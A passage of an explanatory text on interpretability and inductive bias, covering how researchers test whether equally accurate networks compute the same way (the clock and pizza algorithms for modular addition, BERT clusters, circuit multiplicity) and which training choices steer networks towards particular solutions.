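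## Finding out whether two networks compute their answers the same way

If two networks give the same answers on every ordinary case and stress test a developer has tried, the developer can only find out whether they work differently by looking inside them. This can reveal a difference before any input does, but researchers disagree about what counts as the same computation, even in networks that only add two numbers.

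### What can be compared

The most direct way to compare two networks is to match the units of one to those of the other, then compare the weights. If the matched weights are almost identical, the networks almost certainly work the same way. Remaining differences are only weak evidence that the networks work differently, because the matching may have missed a symmetry.

A developer can also run both networks on the same inputs and record the activity of their hidden units. A common measure of similarity is how well a linear formula predicts one network's activity from the other's. The units don't have to match one to one. If one network holds x₁ and x₂ in two units and the other holds x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, a linear formula can convert either pair into the other exactly. But activity alone doesn't show which information a network uses. Two horse detectors might both represent the amount of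 grass in a picture, even if only one relies on it to detect horses.

Researchers find out what a network uses by changing an internal value and watching the output. The result can depend on the kind of change. Suppose a unit always has the value 5 and the next layer subtracts 5. The unit carries no information about the input, so replacing its value with one recorded on another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero disrupts the network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an experiment on language models where these two interventions gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. It also cites earlier findings that when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can take over, which can make an important component look unimportant.

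A developer can change features of the input and compare which changes affect each network's answers. This shows which features each network relies on, but two networks can rely on the same features and combine them differently.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that sums wrap around after 58. There are only 3,481 possible input pairs, so researchers can test them all. The paper's two main example networks both get every pair right, so their answers never differ.

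Both networks begin by placing each number on a circle. With 12 numbers instead of 59, each step around the circle is 30°, and the number n has coordinates (cos 30n°, sin 30n°). In the sum 11 + 3, which gives 2, the number 11 is at 330°, or (0.87, −0.5), and 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1).

Neel Nanda and other researchers had already found one method, now called the clock, in similar networks:

1. Multiply the coordinates of the two points to get a new point, (x₁x₂ − y₁y₂, x₁y₂ + y₁x₂). Here that is (0.5, 0.87).
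2. This point is at 60°, because the multiplication adds the two angles, and 330° + 90° is a full turn plus 60°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the new point. The number 2 is at 60° and scores 1, while its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87.

Zhong and colleagues named the other method the pizza, because it uses the inside of the circle:

1. Average the two points. The average of (0.87, −0.5) and (0, 1) is (0.43, 0.25), which is at 30° and halfway from the centre to the edge.
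2. Double the angle. A network can do this approximately without multiplying, by turning the average (x, y) into the point (|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2). Here that is (0.18, 0.35), at about 63°.
3. Score each answer by how far this point extends in that answer's direction. The number 2 scores 0.40, 3 scores 0.35 and 1 scores 0.34, so 2 wins.

Doubling works because the average always lies at half the sum of the two angles or directly opposite, and both directions give the same result when doubled. The clock method has to multiply one input by the other, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets each token's contribution according to what the tokens are. The pizza method needs only sums and absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues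 checked the doubling step by trying every input, and examines how the network's layer carries it out.

The pizza has a weakness that the clock does not. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre, which has no direction. With exact doubling, the score for the right answer equals the distance of the average from the centre:

| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
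|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the clock network got every answer right with three.

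### How to tell the clock from the pizza

The two networks give the same answers, but they give different scores to the possible answers. If neighbouring numbers are separated by an angle w on a circle, the scores for an answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The pizza's extra factor depends on the distance between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by a − b, measured how much the right answer's score varied within each group, and divided the average of these variations by the variation over all pairs. The result, which they call distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the distance explains most of the variation and near 1 if it explains almost none. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

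Zhong and colleagues' other measure compares the gradients of the scores with respect to the two points. The pizza adds the points first, so a small movement of either one has the same effect on the scores. In the clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The similarity between the directions of the two gradients, where 1 means exactly the same, averaged 0.99 for the pizza network and 0.33 for the clock network.

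"The Clock and the Pizza" also compares both formulas with the pizza network's output scores. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation. The clock formula still explained about 75%, because the two formulas share a factor. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula might have concluded that it explained the network fairly well, even though the network worked differently.

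### What switches a network from one to the other

The pizza network had constant attention, which always weights both inputs equally, while the clock network had ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use the pizza method and those with mostly ordinary attention the clock method, with a sharp change between them. In wider networks, the change came at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the layers that add and apply ReLU more than it strengthens attention.

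Architecture did not completely determine which method a network used. After several attempts, the researchers trained a network with eight times the usual width and fully ordinary attention that met their definition of a pizza. The method can also change during training. In one run with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded.

Many networks fitted neither the clock nor the pizza description. Among transformers that got every held-out pair right, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, as did about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods these networks used for later study. A developer who tests only for the clock and the pizza will therefore often not find out how a network computes its answers.

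### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. The first remainder means the number is 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and of these only 14 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5.

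In the networks, each circle gives a looser clue. A unit responds to a group of numbers that lie near one another on its circle, and the groups from several circles overlap most at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the circles are chosen at random, the number needed for the right answer to stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of circles their trained networks used grew the same way. When they replaced first-layer units with the simple waves the theory assumes, accuracy usually did not fall. This evidence supports the idea that the networks share a strategy, but they could still carry it out differently. McCracken and colleagues accept this, comparing the clock and the pizza to programs that implement one search algorithm with different data structures.

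Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that trained networks do not use the clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it. The output of attention would lie on a circle if attention multiplied the coordinates, but would fill a disc if it only averaged them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in the values that enter the ReLU units in both kinds of network, including the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

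They then trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which pair of inputs activated each unit most. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two types of transformer differed by only 0.03. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, differed from the other types by 0.17 to 0.29. These networks kept the two positions separate, which produces a torus (a ring doughnut shape).

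Some differences between the transformers remain. On the same kind of scale, their distributions differed by 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for the gradient measure, although neither measure could classify every network correctly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some units in networks with ordinary attention contain both the simpler waves and a term that depends on the sum of the inputs, as expected for the clock. They conclude that attention does only a small part of the multiplication. They suggest that a network's scores can be nearly independent of distance, as in the clock, if its circles compensate well for one another and its units respond to pairs that are further apart.

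The disc is strong evidence against a pure clock, but the differences in the scores are also real. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on how detailed a description of the algorithm is. The question is also unsettled in practice. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still treats the clock as the established mechanism and bases new experiments on it.

Two networks can also look different only because of how researchers describe them. Earlier work had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use waves of every frequency, while those trained on addition used only a few. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced the difference to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying 2 by 6 means multiplying the second power by the third, which gives the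 fifth power, 5. If researchers list the numbers in this order, multiplying them becomes adding their positions, and the apparent difference between the networks disappears.

### Clusters among copies of BERT

Researchers can write down candidate algorithms for modular addition because the task is so small. They can't do this for most tasks, but they can still check whether networks fall into distinct groups. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues did so in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), using the copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. Those copies scored almost the same on ordinary questions but very differently on the HANS sentences.

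Juneja and colleagues took the five networks that did best and the five that did worst on HANS pairs designed to expose the word-overlap shortcut. The loss on ordinary MNLI questions stayed low along straight lines between the weights of two of the best networks, or two of the worst, but rose between one of the best and one of the worst. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, and a method for matching units found no reordering to make. This suggests that differences in the order of units did not cause the rise in loss, though the method could have missed a reordering.

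They grouped all the networks by the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two networks. Suppose the loss at five points along a line is 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The loss between the ends never rises above 0.5, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But the loss at the middle point is 0.2 higher than at the low points on either side, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

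The networks formed two clusters. Those in the smaller cluster tended to behave as if word order didn't matter, so they failed when the HANS sentences used the same words with a different meaning. Those in the larger cluster took more account of grammar, but were more likely to take the shortcut of treating complete clauses as true. Juneja and colleagues found a similar split when the task was recognising duplicate questions, where the clusters differed in how they handled rearranged words.

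Longer training did not bring the clusters together. On the duplicate-question task, some networks near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but those well inside either cluster moved further in. A developer may therefore be able to tell partway through a run which behaviour the network will end up with.

The method is useful because it can find the clusters from ordinary data alone. The developer needs a stress test only to learn what each cluster does. The evidence about mechanism is less direct, because "bag of words" describes how the networks behave on HANS, and Juneja and colleagues did not trace the computation that produces this behaviour. They also report small but significant differences between the clusters' ordinary scores, so the average did carry some information.

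### One network can have many explanations

A researcher who examines two networks separately might explain one with the clock algorithm and the other with the pizza algorithm. These different explanations don't show that the networks work differently unless each network has only one correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively.

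Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A and not B, or B and not A". The researchers wanted to know which of these the network used, and where.

The researchers first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the whole task when everything else is removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, but often more than one interpretation fit. Suppose a unit's value is the sum of the two inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "A or B" if values above 0.5 count as "true", and "A and B" if the cutoff is 1.5. Both interpretations fit every observation. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations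 in total, an average of 535.8 each.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. To test each possible match, they ran the network on two inputs, copied an internal value from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. The interventions therefore did not single out one explanation, although interventions are usually stronger evidence than observation.

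The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

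Finding a different explanation for each of two networks does not prove that they work differently, because both explanations might fit both networks. A fairer comparison tests the same candidate explanations on both networks in the same way. If an explanation fits one network perfectly and a thorough search finds no match for it in the other, that is evidence that they work differently. In a large network, however, nobody can search thoroughly enough to be sure that there is no match.

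These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large ones might behave differently. Later studies suggest that the problem persists. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found several valid circuits for the same behaviour in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and concludes that they carry out the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the researcher's choices during the analysis and also found different circuits, but these were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. Comparing two language models may therefore be more reliable on questions that both answer confidently.

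Some researchers may not need a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation of a network could likewise be good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. A developer who wants to know whether two networks will behave alike on new inputs has a practical aim like this, but needs an explanation whose predictions are also correct for those inputs.

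### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing between explanations. They ask whether two networks share an algorithm without first writing the algorithm down. Their idea is that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The method therefore compares families of networks instead of individual ones:

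1. For each network, find the parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Change those parts at random to make a variant. It should still use the same algorithm, since the parts that matter are untouched.
3. Check whether the network's internal activity is more like that of its own variant or that of the other network. Linear formulas that predict one from the other, in both directions, measure the similarity.
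4. Do the same for the other network, and repeat with new variants.

If the networks share an algorithm, each should resemble its own variant more closely only about half the time. After n rounds there are 2n comparisons. If s is the number in which a network is closer to its own variant, Sun and Toneva define

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

With 100 rounds, 110 such results out of 200 give a congruity of 0.9, which suggests that the two networks use the same algorithm. If there are 190 such results, the congruity is 0.1, which suggests that they use different algorithms.

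Sun and Toneva first tested the method on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six solutions by hand, four that sorted the list and two that counted its entries, and generated 100 variants of each with different weights and architectures. All were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also gave some indication of how different the algorithms were.

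Sun and Toneva then compared versions of GPT-2 with Pythia, a family of language models trained in many sizes. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this, while Pythia models share a different one. Congruity scores were consistent with that finding, averaging 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other and 0.13 between them. The researchers could not explain why two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected.

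If the Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 160 million weights share an algorithm, researchers can study the smaller one to learn about the larger one. But models in a family also share training data and many design details, which could make their internal activity similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The hand-built networks are better evidence on this point because their architecture varied while the algorithm stayed the same.

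Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what we can infer from similar activity. Let d be the distance between two networks' internal representations. If we ignore small error terms, the distance between their algorithms is at least d/(λ + 1) and at most d + κ₁ + κ₂. Here λ limits how sharply the representations can change when the computation changes slightly, and κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much networks using each algorithm can vary. So a large d shows that the algorithms differ if λ is not too large, but a small d shows that they are alike only if κ₁ and κ₂ are also small. κ₁ and κ₂ are large when the description of the algorithm is very general. For example, "adds two numbers modulo 59" fits every network that gets the sums right, so two networks can share this algorithm even if one uses the clock and the other uses the pizza.

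The method requires a researcher to choose a level of detail, and because it uses linear formulas, it may miss similarities that take a more complicated form. The researcher also needs some knowledge of the circuit, because the variants must change only parts that do not matter. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took this knowledge from earlier studies of the same task. A developer with two equal-scoring networks and a new task would have to find the circuits first, and how they did so could affect the result.

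## What steers training towards one solution rather than another

Inspecting two trained networks can show how they differ, but not why training produced those two. Each training run returns one member of the near-optimal set, and any given training procedure returns some members far more often than others. This tendency, called inductive bias, depends on the starting weights, the network's design, the data and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Mathematicians have proved which solution training reaches for a few simple models, but most of the evidence for deep networks comes from experiments.

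### The solution closest to the start

The clearest result concerns linear models, which compute w·x from weights w and an input x. With squared error, the gradient for a training case with target y is 2(w·x − y)x, which is a multiple of the input. However many steps gradient descent takes, the total change in the weights is therefore a combination of training inputs. Any two weight settings that fit the data perfectly give the same output for every training input, so the difference between them is at right angles to all those inputs. By Pythagoras's theorem, gradient descent must end at the perfect solution closest to its starting weights w₀, which is

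w = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀).

Here X lists the training inputs, y now lists the targets, and the pseudo-inverse X⁺ gives the smallest weight change that produces the required change in the outputs. A run that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest norm, or length. The proof requires that the steps are small enough and that some setting of the weights fits the data perfectly. This result explains why the horse detector with two equal features kept the difference between its starting weights throughout training.

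The result changes if the developer uses another optimiser or builds the same function differently. Suppose the only training case has input (2, 1) and target 5, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly. Gradient descent from zero moves in the direction (2, 1) and stops at (2, 1). Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Here that makes the two steps equal, so Adam stops at about (1.67, 1.67).

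Now suppose the developer replaces each weight with a difference of two squares, w = u² − v², and trains u and v by gradient descent with very small steps. This turns the model into a simple two-layer network, although it can still compute only linear functions. If every u and v starts at the same value, both w₁ and w₂ start at zero, as before, but the endpoint depends on what that value was:

| Training procedure | Final weights | Output for a new input (1, 3) |
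|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on w | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Adam on w | (1.67, 1.67) | 6.7 |
| Gradient descent on u and v, starting at 10 | (2.00, 1.00) | 5.0 |
| Gradient descent on u and v, starting at 0.01 | (2.49, 0.02) | 2.5 |

All four models have zero training loss. The last one relies almost entirely on one feature because the gradient for u is proportional to u, so larger values grow faster. When u and v start very small, the weight with the larger input grows to nearly its final size before the other has moved much. When they start at 10, u and v need to change by only a tiny fraction, so they behave like the weights of an ordinary linear model. Researchers call this lazy learning, because the network mostly keeps the features it started with. In feature learning, the network changes its features substantially to suit the task.

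Mathematicians have proved that starting with very small weights leads this kind of two-layer model to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to use few features. They have also proved that a linear classifier, trained with a standard loss on two classes that a flat boundary can separate, approaches the boundary with the widest margin. A very wide deep network with suitably scaled weights is close to lazy, so the closest-solution result approximately applies to it. That result doesn't extend to networks that learn features, because their gradients change direction as the features change.

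### A preference for simple functions

Another explanation starts from what a network would compute if its weights were random. Consider a single unit that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise, where each input is 0 or 1. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the unit gives the same output for all inputs in about 55% of draws. It computes "both inputs are 1" in only about 1.5%. It never computes "exactly one input is 1", because no values of w₁, w₂ and b produce that function.

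In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued that larger networks have a similar bias. They relied on a bound from information theory, which limits the probability that random weights produce a function f to about

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + c),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and c do not depend on f. The bound implies that most complicated functions must be rare, but it does not imply that every simple function is common. No program can calculate K(f) for every function, so researchers use substitutes such as the size of a compressed file.

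The bound applies to networks with random weights. To extend it to trained networks, we need the conjecture that gradient descent finds each function that fits the data about as often as random sampling would if we kept only the samples that fit. Experiments on small networks support this as an approximation. It cannot be exactly right, because the choice of optimiser affects which functions training finds.

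A simple solution may also be the wrong one. "Answer yes if all the words match" is a simpler rule than English grammar, but it fails on the HANS sentences. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to look for solutions that ordinary training misses. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and feeds its hidden activity back into itself. The researchers trained these networks one after another and penalised each for activity that a linear formula could predict from the earlier networks' activity. Ordinarily trained networks kept information in stable or slowly changing patterns of activity, while the new ones kept it in patterns that changed continually. Some of the new networks did better on difficult shifted tests.

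### Effective complexity as a tie-breaker

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a more exact account of how simplicity can break a tie. It describes Bayesian learning, which begins with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates those probabilities as data arrive. The probability of a region of weights after n training cases is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

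F ≈ nL + λ log n.

L is the lowest average loss in the region, where loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The learning coefficient, λ, measures effective complexity. It describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the limit on loss gets closer to L. The volume V(ε) of weights whose loss is within ε of L is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε. Around an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, λ is d/2. It is smaller if some changes to the weights leave the loss the same. In the two-feature model, only the sum of the weights affects the loss, so λ is 1/2, as for a bowl with one weight.

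If two regions have the same L, the one with the smaller λ has the lower free energy. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds in its favour are n, the number of training cases, raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 training cases, a region with λ = 10 is 10,000², or 100 million, times as probable as one with λ = 12.

More data can reverse a preference for the simpler region if the more complex one has a lower loss. Suppose the complex region's average loss is lower by 0.001 and its λ is higher by 10. Its advantage from the lower loss grows in proportion to n, while its disadvantage from the higher λ grows only with log n. The simpler region is more probable up to about 117,000 cases, and the complex one is more probable beyond that.

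Watanabe proved the formula for Bayesian learning, under technical conditions and in the limit of many cases. Gradient descent does not update probabilities over all weights, so it is a conjecture that the formula applies to deep networks. On small problems, training sometimes moves in sudden steps from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss, the order the formula suggests as the number of cases grows. But a training run reuses much the same data, so taking more steps is not equivalent to increasing n. For large networks, researchers also have to estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained solution.

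Even an exact value of λ would not distinguish every pair of networks with the same average score. The horse detectors with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) lie in the same straight valley, where L and λ are the same at every point. The formula therefore cannot be used to choose between them, although they react very differently to grass.

### Starting weights, data order and dropout

The linear proof suggests that starting weights should matter more than the order of the training cases. If a linear model can fit its data perfectly, gradient descent reaches the perfect solution closest to its starting weights, whatever the order of the cases. Different starting weights can therefore lead to different solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a similar dependence in a nonlinear network of only two units, where the initial connections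 determined which type of solution training reached.

Apicella and colleagues compared the two influences, together with dropout, in larger networks. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness in each pool and holding the others fixed. In a further pool, all the sources varied, as in normal training. They used simple layered networks on three datasets of numerical measurements, including features of spoken letters and handwritten digits, and a ResNet on the image collections Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

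Changing the starting weights often left fewer networks in the near-optimal set than changing the data order or dropout, because it made accuracy vary more. The set included every network in the pool that performed close to the best one, so greater variation left fewer networks close enough to qualify. Suppose networks must be within 0.5 percentage points of the best, and accuracies follow a bell curve. The best of 100 networks will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. About 99 of the networks then qualify if the standard deviation is 0.1 points, but only about 20 if it is 0.3 points.

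Even so, the smaller sets from different starting weights often showed more disagreement. Apicella and colleagues measured this by ambiguity, here the share of cases on which at least two networks in a set disagreed. Adding networks to a set never lowers its ambiguity, so the smaller sets' greater disagreement cannot be due to their size. Varying the data order or dropout tended to produce many good networks that mostly agreed.

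The researchers also used four methods of estimating feature importance to compare which input features seemed to matter when two networks gave the same answer. On the numerical datasets, networks with different starting weights generally had the least overlap between their lists of most important features. On images, the effects of the three sources of randomness differed less. Changing the starting weights is therefore the better way to get a varied set of candidates, and fixing them does more to make answers repeatable than fixing the data order. Results varied between datasets, so neither rule is certain to hold on a new task.

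### The choice of optimiser

Developers usually choose an optimiser for its speed or its score. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters when the scores are nearly the same. Their networks forecast the next day's volatility, or how much a share price would move, for large American companies in the S&P 500. They combined four kinds of network with three optimisers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small batches of cases; Adam; and Muon, which adjusts a whole table of weights together so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. They trained each of the 12 combinations with 13 seeds and tested them on 564,795 held-out observations.

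The average scores hardly separated the combinations. In 59 of the 66 possible pairings, a statistical test found no clear difference in average error. This does not prove that the averages are equal, so Cortesi and colleagues also counted the pairs they could show to be equal within a small tolerance. Most of the networks had a squared error of around 0.58. The researchers could show equality for 31 pairs within a tolerance of 0.005, and for none within 0.001. A simple linear formula based on past averages had an error of 0.567, lower than that of every neural network.

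To compare the functions, they measured the distance between two networks' forecasts:

D = √[(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²].

Two forecasters can have the same average error and still be far apart on this measure, if one is too high where the other is too low. For the simplest kind of network, repeated runs with Adam were 0.040 apart on average, and repeated runs with Muon were 0.012 apart. An Adam run and a Muon run were 0.054 apart on average, about a third more than two Adam runs. For transformers, switching between Adam and Muon made no reliable difference beyond that of changing the seed.

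In a stricter test, they gave all three optimisers the same starting weights and batches, in the same order. They did this from three different starts for each kind of network, for 36 runs in all. In 11 of 12 comparisons, forecasts from networks trained with two different optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as forecasts from repeated runs of either one. The exception was again Adam and Muon on transformers. Randomness in the starting weights or data order therefore cannot explain most of the differences.

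Forecasts from networks trained with two different optimisers differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, so the networks still made mostly the same errors. Their typical errors differed by less than 0.7%, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed almost all of the difference between their forecasts. When the researchers used the forecasts to rank shares and build portfolios, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between portfolios with similar returns for their risk. One type of recurrent network also gave more weight to recent days when trained with Adam, and more to a period further back when trained with Muon.

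Cortesi and colleagues tuned two settings separately for each optimiser: the learning rate, which sets the step size, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and is itself a source of inductive bias. Their results therefore compare complete optimiser settings and do not isolate the effect of the update rule. Share prices are also very noisy, which may allow more varied solutions than a task with clear answers would.

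### What makes repeated runs more alike

A developer may want to control how much repeated runs differ, and not just know that they do. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, summarise experiments on 3,400 recurrent networks. The networks learned four tasks from neuroscience: remembering a set of on-off signals, comparing two values separated by a delay, producing a regular wave, and keeping track of a position from information about movement. Each network updated its hidden activity h by

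hₜ = tanh(W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ + b),

where xₜ is the input at step t and b is a list of constants. The researchers trained 50 networks per condition until each reached the same low training error for its task, then compared them at three levels:

- For behaviour, they tested the networks on sequences twice as long as those in training and measured how much the responses varied.
- For internal activity, they compared how the hidden units' activity changed over time, using a method that looks for the same pattern of change even if its shape is stretched or rotated.
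- For weights, they measured the distance between the tables W_h of two networks after allowing for the order of the units.

They varied the difficulty of the task, the strength of feature learning, the width of the network and the use of penalties that simplify its structure. The effects were:

| Change | Internal activity | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
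| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Structural penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and Rajan made tasks harder by adding more inputs and outputs, lengthening the delay, or requiring the network to keep track of something extra. Networks trained on the harder tasks were more alike in activity and behaviour, probably because fewer computations can meet all the demands of a harder task. Their weights, however, were further apart. Huang and Rajan hypothesise that solving a harder task takes more independent dimensions of weight space, which leaves the solutions further from one another.

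The researchers divided the network's output by a number γ to vary feature learning independently. With a larger γ, training must change the hidden activity more to produce the same output. Networks with a small γ stayed close to their random starting features, so each kept peculiarities of its seed. Networks with a large γ developed similar activity to one another, but their weights changed more during training and ended further apart.

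In one sentence of the summary, Huang and Rajan write that stronger feature learning made behaviour on unfamiliar sequences more consistent. But they report the opposite in their heading, the caption of the relevant figure and the next paragraph. They suggest that strong feature learning may fit the network so closely to the training task that it becomes very sensitive to changes. The table above follows this second reading. If this is right, networks can have more similar activity on ordinary data but less similar behaviour on shifted data, so a developer can't use similar activity to predict similar behaviour.

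Making a network wider normally pushes it towards lazy learning, so the researchers held the strength of feature learning constant when they varied the width. Wider networks were then more alike at every level. Penalties that drove many weights to zero or limited activity to a few main patterns also made networks more alike at every level. Huang and Rajan reason that such penalties remove features the task does not need, which would otherwise differ from seed to seed.

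These are small networks of one basic type, and the researchers matched their training errors, not their held-out errors. Networks can also become more consistent without behaving better. Almost all of the 100 copies of BERT failed on passive sentences, and a penalty that made them even more consistent would have helped only if it also changed what they learned.

### Whether larger models converge

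The effect of width fits a broader claim that networks become more alike as they grow. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues, is the best-known version of this claim. It argues that large models are moving towards a shared representation of the world, even when one is trained on images and another on text. It gives three reasons: fewer representations suit a model that has to do many tasks, a larger model is more likely to be able to reach the best one, and a bias towards simplicity narrows the options further.

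Huh and colleagues mainly compared models by finding an input's nearest neighbours in each model's internal representation and counting how many the two models shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a sign of large differences.

Some other measures of similarity can rise with network size, and so suggest convergence, even when the networks have nothing in common. Suppose a researcher fits a linear formula to predict one network's activity from another's on 10,000 inputs. With 100 unrelated units as predictors, the formula will explain about 1% of the variation by chance, and with 1,000 it will explain about 10%. Testing the formula on new inputs, or subtracting the score of a formula fitted to shuffled data, removes this effect.

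Comparing the models' predictions avoids the problem. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared Pythia models trained on the same text but with different starting weights and data orders. Izzo measured the gap between two models' next-token probabilities by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives each 0.5, the total variation is 0.1.

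Izzo also compared each model with the training text. If a passage occurs 100 times in the text and "the" comes next in 30 of them, a model that had perfectly memorised the text would give "the" a probability of 0.3. This model would have the lowest possible average training loss if there were no limits on what it could compute. For models with 70 million weights, two training runs differed from each other more than a run typically differed from the text. For the two larger sizes with repeated runs, a run typically differed more from the text than from another run. Random choices in training therefore mattered less in larger models, and the remaining differences from the text were mostly shared across runs.

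This is good evidence that larger models converge on familiar text, but it covers only passages from the training data, and the models tested are far smaller than current ones. The convergence was also uneven, as it was between common and rare words in Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments. The gap between two runs was close to zero for a growing share of passages but remained moderate for many others.

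Differences persist in other settings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained with the same loss to produce several rhythms developed more than one internal arrangement, although the relative independence of the units that produced the slow theta rhythm was mostly consistent across runs. Such differences can affect safety, since the 150 language models of Chang and colleagues refused different requests depending on their pretraining run. These results don't contradict the Pythia comparison, which covered only familiar text.

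### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

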